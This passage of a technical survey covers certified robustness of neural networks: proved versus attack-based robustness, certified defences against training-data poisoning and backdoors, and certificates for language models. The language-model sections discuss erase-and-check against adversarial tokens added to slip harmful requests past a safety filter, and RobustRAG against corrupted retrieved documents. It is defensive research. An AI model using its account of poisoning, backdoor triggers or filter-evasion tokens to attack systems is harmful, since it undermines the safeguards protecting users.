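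Comparisons between training methods are less reliable than they look. *CTBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, found that almost all the methods it tested beat their published results when their settings were tuned properly. Kaulen and colleagues then beat many of the benchmark's results by searching over more settings at once. Like others in the field, they tuned on the test images, which inflates results. When they instead tuned on a fifth of the training images, held out from training, every method performed worse at 2/255, although having fewer training images may explain some of the drop.

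With careful tuning, the early interval method does about as well at 8/255 as its successors, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Their conclusion applies to methods based on interval bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders on CIFAR-10 at this radius, so certified training can do better than the figures of around 35%.

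### Proved and apparent robustness at 8/255

Networks trained without regard to proofs look far more robust. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, tests networks with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. As of April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 network classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255.

That 73.71% is an upper bound for one network, while the 35.49% for CNN-7 is a lower bound for another, so better verification of either network would not close the gap between them. CNN-7 can't exceed 36.83% however good the verifier is. If the leading network's true figure is near 73.71%, a defender who insists on proofs from a network like CNN-7 gives up about half of the robust decisions, as well as 36 points of ordinary accuracy. Requiring proofs does not explain all of this loss, because the leading network is much larger and its developers added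 300 million artificially generated images to its training data.

Upper bounds can also fall after publication. The second network in the ranking scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but another attack reduced the figure to 73.10%. A certificate for the leading network would rule out such revisions for the inputs it covered.

### Random noise and limited queries

All the bounds so far concern an attacker who can find the worst change in the ball. Real threats of the same radius may be weaker. Sensor noise isn't chosen to cause errors, and someone attacking a remote service may get only a few hundred queries before the service blocks them. A certificate covers both threats, but a network without one may still resist them.

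For random noise, the relevant measure is *probabilistic robustness*. It requires only that a random change from the perturbation set alter the decision with a probability below a stated limit. The definition must specify how the changes are distributed. For the example network at (1, 1, 0.5) with ε = 0.6, an attacker can always change the decision. If each feature instead changes by a random amount, uniformly between −0.6 and 0.6, the decision changes only when the changes to x₂ and x₃ add up to less than −1. This has a probability of 1/72, or about 1.4%.

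An attacker who keeps trying independent random changes succeeds within k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success per attempt. With p = 1/72, 50 attempts succeed about half the time and 200 attempts about 94% of the time. A limit on queries gives real protection here, though an attacker who learns from each answer can do better than this formula predicts.

When a model has many features, deliberate changes can do harm even if random changes of the same size are nearly harmless. In the weighted sum of 100,000 features from the first section, deliberate changes move the score by 7. The same changes with random signs typically move it by only 0.007 × 0.01 × √100,000 ≈ 0.02, so a test with random noise would practically never reveal the weakness.

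Probabilistic robustness means only that harmful changes are rare, so sampling is enough to establish it. If n random changes all leave the decision unaltered, the probability of failure is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 0.3% for 1,000 samples. A smoothing certificate also relies on sampling, but a valid one guarantees that no change within the radius alters the decision. Probabilistic robustness suits a camera with a noisy sensor, provided the assumed noise matches the real noise, but it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare harmful changes.

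Some results from VNN-COMP 2026 suggest how much knowledge of the network can help in finding counterexamples. SobolBox uses only the network's outputs, while SuperSimple follows the gradient. Both ran on the same type of computer, with 20 seconds for each of 1,080 problems about reworded sentences. Ladner and colleagues credited SobolBox with 203 counterexamples and SuperSimple with 662. The advantage isn't universal, since SobolBox found 49 of the 50 counterexamples in a group of artificial logic problems. These results are for particular search programs, so a better search that uses only outputs might find more.

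### When radius measures an attacker's cost

Radius is a fair measure of the attacker's expense or risk when it grows with the size of the change, at roughly the same rate for every input. The loan applicant described earlier comes close to meeting this condition if the risk of discovery grows with the total misstatement. Even then, a false income and a false address may carry different risks, and the defender would have to rescale the features to make equal distances represent equal risks. Jung and Szyller treat failures at smaller radii as more severe, which makes sense under the same condition.

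Often the attack instead becomes harder in a single step. Someone who can upload an edited picture can make a change of 8/255 as easily as one of 2/255 if nobody notices either. The useful figure is then the height of the curve at the point where people start to notice, and good results at smaller radii provide no extra protection.

In other cases the radius reflects what verifiers can handle. The winning tool in VNN-COMP 2026 proved 93 of the 100 properties about a robot's moving camera, but only for the tiny movements described earlier. An attacker can make a larger movement just as easily, so the high score is weak evidence of resistance to tampering.

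Radius also doesn't measure an attacker's skill or computing effort. Enlarging the ball can only add counterexamples, so finding one generally becomes easier. An unskilled attacker who doesn't mind being noticed may therefore have a much larger radius than an expert who must stay hidden.

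## Attackers who change the training data

The certificates described so far take the trained network as given. An attacker who can alter the training data, for example by posting pictures that a developer's web crawler will collect, changes the network itself and can affect every decision it makes afterwards. Attacks of this kind are known as *poisoning*. A certificate against poisoning has a familiar form, but its perturbation set C(D) contains altered versions of the training set D. If f(x; D) stands for the class that a network trained on D assigns to the input x, the certificate is a proof that

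for every D′ in C(D): f(x; D′) = f(x; D)

### Why training is harder to certify than a decision

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gives two main reasons why training is harder to certify than a single decision. First, a decision depends on one input, but training depends on a large set of examples, and the attacker can change many of them together. Second, training is a much longer calculation. Each step runs the network on a batch of examples, works backwards to find the gradient, and adjusts the weights, so one altered example influences every later step. The weights, which are fixed when only the input changes, also become uncertain, and each layer then multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain inputs.

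Even very simple models are hard to certify against attackers who change the training data. A classifier that computes a single weighted sum is trivial to certify once it is trained, but Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) that finding how many training labels an attacker must change to alter one of its decisions is NP-complete.

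### What the attacker can change, and why

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounded attacker by three limits: the number of examples n that the attacker may alter, the largest change ε to their features, and the largest change ν to their labels. For an attacker who can only mislabel examples, such as a dishonest contractor, ε is zero, while for one who supplies pictures but doesn't label them, ν is zero. A stronger attacker can replace up to n examples with anything.

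The attacker's goal determines what the defender has to prove:

- **General damage.** The attacker wants the network to perform badly overall, so the defender needs an upper limit on its average error.
- **Targeted errors.** The attacker wants particular inputs misclassified, so the defender needs certificates for those inputs.
- **Backdoors.** The attacker trains the network to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Sosnin and colleagues cite a lane detector that misread road markings when a traffic cone was in view. A proof has to cover the altered training data and the trigger together.

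### Voting over separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each part, and returns the class with the most votes. A fixed formula, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each example to its part. Adding or removing an example therefore affects only one part, and so at most one vote. This limit holds without any analysis of the training process.

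Suppose 50 models cast 34 votes for class A and 15 for class B. Nine poisoned examples can change at most nine votes, so in the worst case nine votes move from A to B, and A still wins by 25 to 24. In general, the number of changes that cannot alter the decision is half the gap between the top two classes, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, one vote is subtracted from the gap before halving it.

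"Poisoned" here means inserted or removed. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. The same vote therefore survives any nine insertions but only four alterations.

Even if an attacker has already inserted up to nine examples into the training data, the certificate shows that the decision would have been the same without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger works only when the training data is poisoned.

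The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small share of the data. The last column of the table gives the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Images | Attacker | Models | Accuracy without attack | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | inserts or removes images | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
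| CIFAR-10 | inserts or removes images | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | inserts or removes images | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |
| MNIST | inserts or removes images | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | changes labels only | 50 | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | changes labels only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

Using more models allows larger certificates, up to about k/2, but only if the models remain accurate enough to agree. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, each model trains on about 1,000 images and is right only 56% of the time on its own. If the attacker can change only labels, each model can learn general features from all the images and take only the labels from its own part. This explains the much better results in the last two rows.

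Training the 50 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, because each model had little training data. The defender also has to store all 50 models and run them for every decision.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger certificates by using each example to train several of the models that vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate is roughly proportional to the size of the training set divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the answer. If this is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its models learn from as few examples as possible.

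### Following the weights through training

Abstract Gradient Training uses a single model and calculates which weights an attacker could have produced. Its fastest version stores an interval for each weight.

1. Start each weight at its known initial value, so that every interval has zero width.
2. For each example in the next batch, bound the gradient over all weights in the current intervals and all permitted changes to the example, using the interval arithmetic described earlier.
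3. Bound the average gradient of the batch, assuming that the attacker picks the worst n examples.
4. Multiply this range by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and subtract the result from the weight intervals.
5. Repeat until training ends, then bound the class scores over all the weights in the final intervals. If the predicted class always has the highest score, the decision is certified.

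An attacker who can insert any training example could insert one with an enormous gradient. The defender therefore has to *clip* the gradients, limiting each value to a fixed range. Clipping can change the model that training produces, and the certificate applies only to the model trained with clipping.

If an attacker replaces two examples in a batch of 100, and gradients are clipped to between −1 and 1, each replacement can change an example's gradient for any one weight by at most 2. The sum of the gradients then changes by at most 4 and the average by at most 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight shifts by at most 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. The method also uses the gradients of the real examples, which can tighten this limit. If those gradients are all close to zero for some weight, the shift is at most about 0.002.

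The example network shows how weight intervals lead to a certificate. Its formula contains eleven weights and constants, counting those equal to zero. Suppose poisoning could have shifted each of them by up to t. At (1, 1, 0.5), the first unit outputs at least 2 − 3.5t and the second at most 0.5 + 3.5t, so the margin is at least

(1 − t)(2 − 3.5t) − (1 + t)(0.5 + 3.5t) − 0.5 − t = 1 − 10.5t

The decision is certified for t below about 0.095. If every training step added 0.004 to t, the certificate would last for 23 steps, but in practice the intervals can grow faster.

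The proof also assumes that the order of the examples, the initial weights and the training settings are the same with and without the attack. The limit n applies to each batch separately. If a defender knows only that the whole dataset contains at most n poisoned examples, the certificate still holds but allows for far more poisoning than is possible.

### Why the intervals widen

In the first step, only the replaced examples have uncertain gradients. From the second step on, the weights are uncertain too, so the gradients of the other 98 examples also have ranges. Lorenz and colleagues, who use the same interval approach, show that the intervals never shrink, because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths.

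Real training often shrinks the deviations that an attacker causes. Suppose a single weight w has gradient w − 1, so training pulls it towards 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step replaces w with w − 0.1(w − 1), which equals 0.9w + 0.1, so any earlier deviation shrinks by 10% per step. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of w in the first expression as independent, so its bound on the deviation grows by 10% per step instead. If the attacker can add up to 0.004 at every step, the true deviation never exceeds 0.04, but the interval bound reaches 0.66 after 30 steps.

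The method also lets the attacker choose a different set of n examples for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues measured the combined effect on a toy problem with 128 training points, a ten-parameter model and one flipped label. After 14 steps, the widths of the intervals added up to 339.7. The exact ranges, calculated for each parameter with integer programming, added up to 15.3. The intervals took 2.2 seconds to compute and the exact ranges took 54 minutes.

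### What the case studies certified

Sosnin and colleagues tested the interval version on four larger tasks.

One network predicted household power consumption from a dataset of about two million readings. The guaranteed limits on its average error remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch. Larger networks, higher learning rates and smaller batches all weakened the guarantee.

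In tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attacker could flip labels. Sosnin and colleagues reduced each image to 32 numbers and trained a linear model for only three steps, each using all 60,000 images. For small numbers of flipped labels, their certificates were better than those of an earlier smoothing method. Voting with 3,000 models gave stronger certificates throughout, but Sosnin and colleagues say it takes about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for their own method. Levine and Feizi's timings suggest that voting takes about eight hours.

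A network had learned to tell normal retinal scans from two kinds of abnormal ones. The researchers then retrained its final part on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen, a third kind of abnormality. The attacker could tamper with the drusen scans. Certified accuracy fell below the original network's accuracy when the attacker could change about 500 scans per batch by more than 0.02 per pixel. When the attacker could change only labels, it fell below that level only with changes to at least 600 scans, or 20% of the drusen scans in each batch. Beyond these limits the certificate is of little use, because a defender could guarantee the original accuracy by not retraining.

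The same network was much weaker against backdoors. Even with clean training data, a change of 0.009 per pixel at the time of use was enough to lower certified accuracy below 50%.

A network that predicts steering angles from road images received extra training on a video with difficult lighting. This improved its predictions for the video, but the certified limit on its error rose with the number of examples that the attacker could mislabel. The limit was also highly sensitive to how far the attacker could change each label.

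In the last two tasks, the researchers retrained only the final layers and made two passes through the data. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes. They also found that the intervals are looser for problems with many classes than for two-class or numerical prediction problems. The results therefore support certifying a short final stage of training, but they don't show that the method could certify a large network trained from scratch.

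### Deleting data and protecting privacy

The same calculation can show what would happen if people withdrew their data. Retraining a network after every deletion request takes a lot of computation, so Sosnin and colleagues suggest computing weight intervals in advance for the removal of any n examples. If a decision is certified over these intervals, retraining without the deleted examples would not change it. The system could therefore stay in service until it had received n requests. Among the attacks they compared, removal also gives the tightest intervals, because the calculation involves no unknown data.

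They argue that user privacy would not be at risk in the meantime. This holds only if the system reveals nothing but certified decisions, because the weights still depend on the deleted data and the exact scores may too.

Another use involves *differential privacy*, a standard that limits how much an output can reveal about any one person. In its simplest form, the standard requires that replacing one person's data change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^b, where b is the privacy budget. A system can meet this standard by adding random noise to its answers. Without further information, a yes-or-no classifier needs enough noise to hide a change from 0 to 1.

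A certificate can reduce the noise. If replacing any n training examples leaves a decision unchanged, the noise only has to hide a change of e^(−bn/6). With a budget of b = 2 and a certificate for n = 15, this is about 0.007. Noise drawn from the paper's distributions would then reverse the answer about 1.3% of the time, compared with 18% without the certificate.

In tests on artificial data, retinal scans and film reviews, this approach kept accuracy close to its noise-free level at budgets up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed. It doesn't help with inputs near the decision boundary, where a single training example may change the answer.

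### Small changes everywhere, and exact answers

FullCert uses weight intervals against a different attacker, who can slightly change every training example and the input at the time of use. Its certified accuracy was 75% on a toy problem with two features, for changes of up to 0.001, and 60% on images of the digits 1 and 7, for changes of up to 0.0001. Random guessing would be right half the time on either task. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary image file, so the second guarantee covers changes too small to matter against an attacker who submits such files.

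Starting from a network already trained on 100 clean examples gave better results. This fits the retinal study, where attackers could target only the last stage of training.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness by encoding the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test in one optimisation problem. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver's bound on the best possible solution is a certificate, which is exact when the attack reaches that bound. This approach gave useful certificates on datasets of 80 to 320 training examples, where interval-type methods certified 0% of test decisions.

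But all the models in these experiments were linear. On a problem with 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, its certificate was still valid but might be too pessimistic.

### Voting with larger models

So far, the certificates for the largest models come from voting. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) used a language model with one billion parameters that chooses which of 150 software tools to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and further trained (fine-tuned) a copy of the model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool.

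The 500 copies together chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running them one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answering about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish between preventing any change in the output, which they call *stability*, and preventing a particular harmful output, which they call *validity*. Suppose 50 models cast 20 votes for A, 18 for B and 12 for a harmful output C. Two poisoned examples can make B win, but C needs at least six to win outright because it has to overtake both A and B. A defender who cares only about preventing C can therefore certify robustness against more poisoned examples.

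Voting may also protect against attacks much larger than the certificate covers, though this isn't guaranteed. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker tested one attack that poisoned 10% of the examples used to teach a model which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but at most 5.73% of the time against a vote of 20.

The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same original model, so an attacker who poisoned that model's training data could influence every vote.

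## Certificates for language models

Voting protects a language model against poisoned training data, but not against someone who rewrites the prompt. Proofs about altered prompts are much less advanced than proofs about altered images. Researchers have such proofs for small text classifiers and for some procedures built around a language model. They can so far prove little about what happens inside the model beyond the effect of tiny numerical changes.

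### What changes when the input is text

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its *embedding*. The network calculates with these numbers, so a verifier can bound a region around them as it would for pixels. But an attacker submits tokens, and almost every point in such a region corresponds to no text.

Inserting a word is harder to handle than replacing one, because it shifts every later word and so changes the network's input for all of them. In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) noted that earlier verifiers either required the text to keep its length or worked only for recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. Their method allows arbitrary edits to the input of a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots.

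Text also has no agreed measure of how much an edit changes its meaning. A small enough ball around a photograph contains only photographs with the same label, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while rewording it completely can leave the meaning intact.

A chatbot's output is also difficult to certify. The chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of many thousands. If it always picks the highest-scoring token, a defender could certify the whole answer by certifying each choice in turn, with the earlier part of the answer held fixed. However, this certificate would fail even if the only change in the answer was a harmless switch from "large" to "big". A proof that rules out harmful answers would be more useful, but it needs a definition of "harmful" that a program can check.

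### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use *attention* to pass information between tokens. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by every token's key to get scores, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

A small example shows why no limit on sensitivity holds for all inputs. Take three tokens, q, T and −T, each a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. The scores for the first token are q², qT and −qT. At q = 0 all three are zero, the weights are equal and the output is 0. As q moves away from 0, the output starts to change at a rate of

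(2T² + 1)/3

This is 67 for T = 10 and 6,667 for T = 100. It grows with the square of T because T multiplies q in the score and is also the value being averaged. Since T can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant covers every input. A finite constant may exist on a bounded region, but it can be far too large to give a useful certificate.

Brau and colleagues describe several ways to limit a transformer's sensitivity to changes in its input. Replacing the dot product in attention with a negative squared distance makes attention Lipschitz, but the limit loosens as the text gets longer. Another design also replaces layer normalisation, a step that rescales each token's numbers and becomes extremely sensitive when those numbers are nearly equal. In October 2026 they wrote that they knew of no transformer with a built-in sensitivity limit that had been certified at radii comparable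 to those for convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. Randomised smoothing can still use a transformer as its base network, because it only counts the network's votes.

### Word substitution and small classifiers

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word of a film review with any word from a fixed list of similar ones. A proof can cover all the possible reviews without checking each one. If a classifier simply adds up a number for each word, a program can find the lowest possible total by picking the lowest-scoring option at each position. For a 20-word review with five options per word, this takes 100 look-ups, whereas there are 95 trillion combinations. For networks with several layers, the researchers drew a box around the embeddings of the options at each position and used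 interval bounds. After certified training, their classifier was right on 75% of reviews under attack, compared with 8% for an ordinarily trained one.

Every permitted review lies inside these boxes, so a proof that holds for the boxes covers every such review. It doesn't cover insertions or paraphrases, and the synonym list may contain a word that changes a particular sentence's meaning. Researchers still use this setting. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), for example, compares certified training for seven network designs, none of them transformers, on film reviews with synonym substitution.

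The safeNLP benchmark, described earlier, uses boxes around sentences and their rewordings. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical queries. Sentence-BERT, a language model, produces the embeddings, and a small network then classifies each sentence from its 30 numbers. The network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and two outputs, with about 4,200 weights and constants in total. Each of the 1,080 verification queries is to determine whether the network gives the right class everywhere in one box.

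According to Ladner and colleagues, the two best verifiers in the 2026 competition solved all the queries within the time limit. They proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662 (61%), so a better verifier could not prove any more on this benchmark. But the proofs start from the embeddings and leave out Sentence-BERT, which is by far the larger network.

### Boxes without sentences

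Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), who designed safeNLP, acknowledge its main weakness in *NLP Verification*. They call it the *embedding gap*, the mismatch between a region of embeddings and the sentences it is supposed to represent. For example, if the embeddings of two sentences differ in all 30 numbers, the smallest box around them has 2³⁰ corners (about a billion), and only two of those corners represent the sentences.

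A counterexample in such a box may therefore not match any text that a person could type. The competition checks only the list of numbers, so the 662 counterexamples don't show how many real sentences would fool the classifiers. A proved box can be misleading too, because it may contain hardly any sentences apart from those used to build it.

The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?". A language model reworded this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If that sentence falls inside the box, a proof of robustness guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong.

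Casadio and colleagues found that shrinking a ball around a sentence makes the ball easier to certify but leaves fewer unseen sentences inside it. Boxes built from rewordings were easier to certify and contained more unseen sentences, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Training the network on the worst points in these boxes raised the share of boxes that a verifier could prove. They recommend also reporting how well the proved regions capture new rewordings and how often they contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Without them, a high share of proofs may mean only that the boxes are small.

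### Checking shortened versions of a prompt

A defender can avoid embeddings by building a procedure around the model. *Erase-and-check*, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), protects a safety filter, a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The attacker starts with a harmful request and adds up to d tokens to get it past the filter. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt and on shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

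If the attacker added at most d tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original, the procedure will reject the altered prompt. The proof assumes only that the filter always gives the same answer to the same text. The certified detection rate is at least the share of unaltered harmful requests that the filter flags.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 120-token prompt and d = 20:

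| Permitted addition | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 2,211 |
| Scattered tokens | more than 10²² |

Only the first takes little compute, and full protection against scattered additions is infeasible at this length. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites this work as an example of how poorly certified defences scale.

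More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a safe prompt, 21 checks would reject about 19% of safe prompts. Errors on overlapping texts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a defender has to measure it.

The certificate covers additions to a request that the filter already recognises. A request that an attacker has reworded is outside the perturbation set. The certificate also does not cover how the language model would have answered.

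### Answering from each document separately

Many chatbots search for documents and pass them to the model along with the question. An attacker who publishes a misleading page may get it into the search results. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes *RobustRAG*, which limits the damage by having the model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers. The attacker is allowed to replace up to k′ of the k retrieved documents with any text.

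For short answers, the argument is the same as for voting over parts of a training set. If seven of ten documents lead to the answer "1912" and two lead to "1913", replacing any two documents can't change the winner.

Longer answers seldom match word for word, so one version of the method counts keywords instead. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers and prompts the model to write a final answer from them. With a threshold of three and one corrupted document, a keyword found in four of the original answers is always kept, and one found in at most one original answer is always dropped. Keywords found in two or three may or may not be kept. To certify a question, the defender runs the model on every combination of these uncertain keywords and takes the worst score against a reference answer. Ten uncertain keywords give 1,024 combinations. Because this certificate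 needs a reference answer, it can measure performance on test questions but can't be computed for new questions once the system is in use.

Answering from ten documents takes ten runs of the model, and the keyword version needs one more to write the final answer. The proof allows a bad document to mislead the model completely, but the model must be able to answer from single good documents, so the method does worse on questions that require facts from two documents. The defender must also know a limit on how many retrieved documents the attacker controls. That limit depends on the search system, and the proof can't establish it.

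### Verifying the transformer itself

Attention is hard for verifiers because it multiplies two uncertain numbers. Suppose a query is 1 + t and a key is 1 − t, with t between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval bounds put their product between 0.25 and 2.25, but the product equals 1 − t², which lies between 0.75 and 1. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes adjustable linear bounds for such products. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses sets called *zonotopes* for fairness certificates. Zonotopes represent uncertain numbers as sums of shared unknowns like t, so a verifier can track which numbers move together.

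*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends zonotopes to keep terms such as t² as well. It also uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the bounds on three weights are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. These bounds alone allow the first and second weights to both be 0.5. But the third is at least 0.2, so the total would then be more than 1. The first weight is therefore always the largest.

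Most of their certificates concern attention inside the network, such as whether an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) keeps its largest weight on the same token. They studied two heads to which earlier research had assigned the same role, both in the first layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They used 60 sentences with a repeated name and allowed each embedding value to change by up to 0.0005. They certified one head on all 60 sentences and the other on only one sentence.

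They also certified final outputs for GPT-2 and for BERT-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters, but these results are weaker than they look. First, the method estimates part of its error by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A smaller factor had let two false certificates through. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests with the larger factors, which is evidence that the certificates hold but doesn't prove it. Second, the largest certified radii, 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The certified region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, so the certificates don't cover any change that an attacker could make by typing text.

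Zhang and colleagues certified attention in the first layer of BERT-tiny over regions spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. Depending on the set of paraphrases, one attention head provably kept its main target in 43% to 57% of cases and the other in 0% to 57%. Larger models remain slow to certify. For a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method took about 45 minutes per input and certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed to break 90.9%.

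Ladner and Althoff start from synonyms instead of a small radius. They verify how closely the simpler stand-in networks that researchers use to interpret a language model match individual layers of GPT-2. Verifiers can't yet propagate a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff run sample sentences up to each layer and build a region around the results. A single proof across the layers would require each region to contain everything the previous layer can output, but at layer 6 their region was about five times too small.

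Better verifiers would not solve the whole problem. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. No sound verifier could certify those predictions against synonym substitution. Some of the changes may be harmless, but next-token certification does not distinguish them from harmful ones.

### Statistical certificates

A defender can also certify how often a model misbehaves, rather than how it behaves in the worst case. This requires a rule for judging answers and a distribution of prompts, such as random combinations of an opening and a question from two long lists. The defender samples prompts, runs the model on them and calculates a confidence bound on the failure rate. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to bound how often a model gives biased answers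 when prompts differ only in the group of people they mention.

The method works for models of any size, including those reachable only through a paid service, and for models whose answers vary from run to run. Under the rule for random changes given earlier, if 3,000 sampled prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the judge is a program that misses half of all failures, the limit rises to about 0.2%.

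Such a bound is useful when prompts come from ordinary users and resemble the sample. Like probabilistic robustness, it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare failures.

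## Explaining a decision by the inputs that settle it

A verifier can test whether a chosen set of features is enough to guarantee a decision, as in the three queries in the first section. Finding a small set that passes takes a series of such tests.

### Sufficient, subset-minimal and smallest

Let S be a set of features of the input x. S is a sufficient explanation at radius ε if

for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i: f(x′) = f(x)

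One ordinary robustness query that varies only the features outside S tests this. A counterexample means that those features form a contrastive explanation.

The set of all features is always sufficient because it leaves nothing to vary, so an explanation is informative only if it is small. A sufficient explanation is *subset-minimal* if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. It is *smallest* if no sufficient explanation has fewer features. Every smallest explanation is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal explanation can have more features than a smallest one.

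To establish that a sufficient set is subset-minimal, it is enough to check that removing each feature on its own breaks the guarantee. Fixing an extra feature can only shrink the perturbation set, so adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. Therefore, if removing one feature breaks the guarantee, removing others along with it does too.

### From prime implicants to a limited radius

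The idea comes from logic. An *implicant* of a formula is a set of variable values that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take, and it is *prime* if none of its values can be dropped. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, applied this to classifiers that compute the probability of a class from a list of features. One of their examples decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. It admits an applicant who has all four. Their list of decisions for all 16 possible applicants implies three subset-minimal explanations:

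- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and a passed exam
- a first application, a passed exam and good grades

Only the pair is smallest.

Shih and colleagues first convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a flow chart of feature tests that gives the same decisions. Even for the simplest classifiers they treat, the known upper bound on the diagram's size grows like 2^(n/2) for n yes-or-no features. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes a more general version that converts a classifier into a logic circuit and uses the circuit to answer questions about explanations and robustness.

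Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva avoided the conversion in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) by encoding a neural network as a mixed-integer programme and having a solver test each candidate set of inputs. They called the results *abductive explanations*. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) lists "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason" as other names for them.

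In all this work the free features could take any value, a requirement that is often too strict for a neural network. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, explained classifications of text as positive or negative, treating each word as a feature. For the phrase "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation was the whole phrase even when each word's embedding could move by only 0.1. They therefore limited the changes, usually to the smallest box around the embeddings of a word's k nearest neighbours. Wu and colleagues used a radius to limit changes to images, and Huang and Marques-Silva gave a general definition of such explanations that works with any of the usual norms.

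Papers define "optimal" explanations differently. Wu and colleagues use the term for subset-minimal explanations, while La Malfa and colleagues use it for explanations with the lowest total cost, where the user assigns a cost to each word. If all words have the same cost, these are the explanations with the fewest words.

### The deletion algorithm

The simplest way to find a subset-minimal explanation is to start with every feature fixed and try to free them one at a time.

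1. Choose an order in which to test the features.
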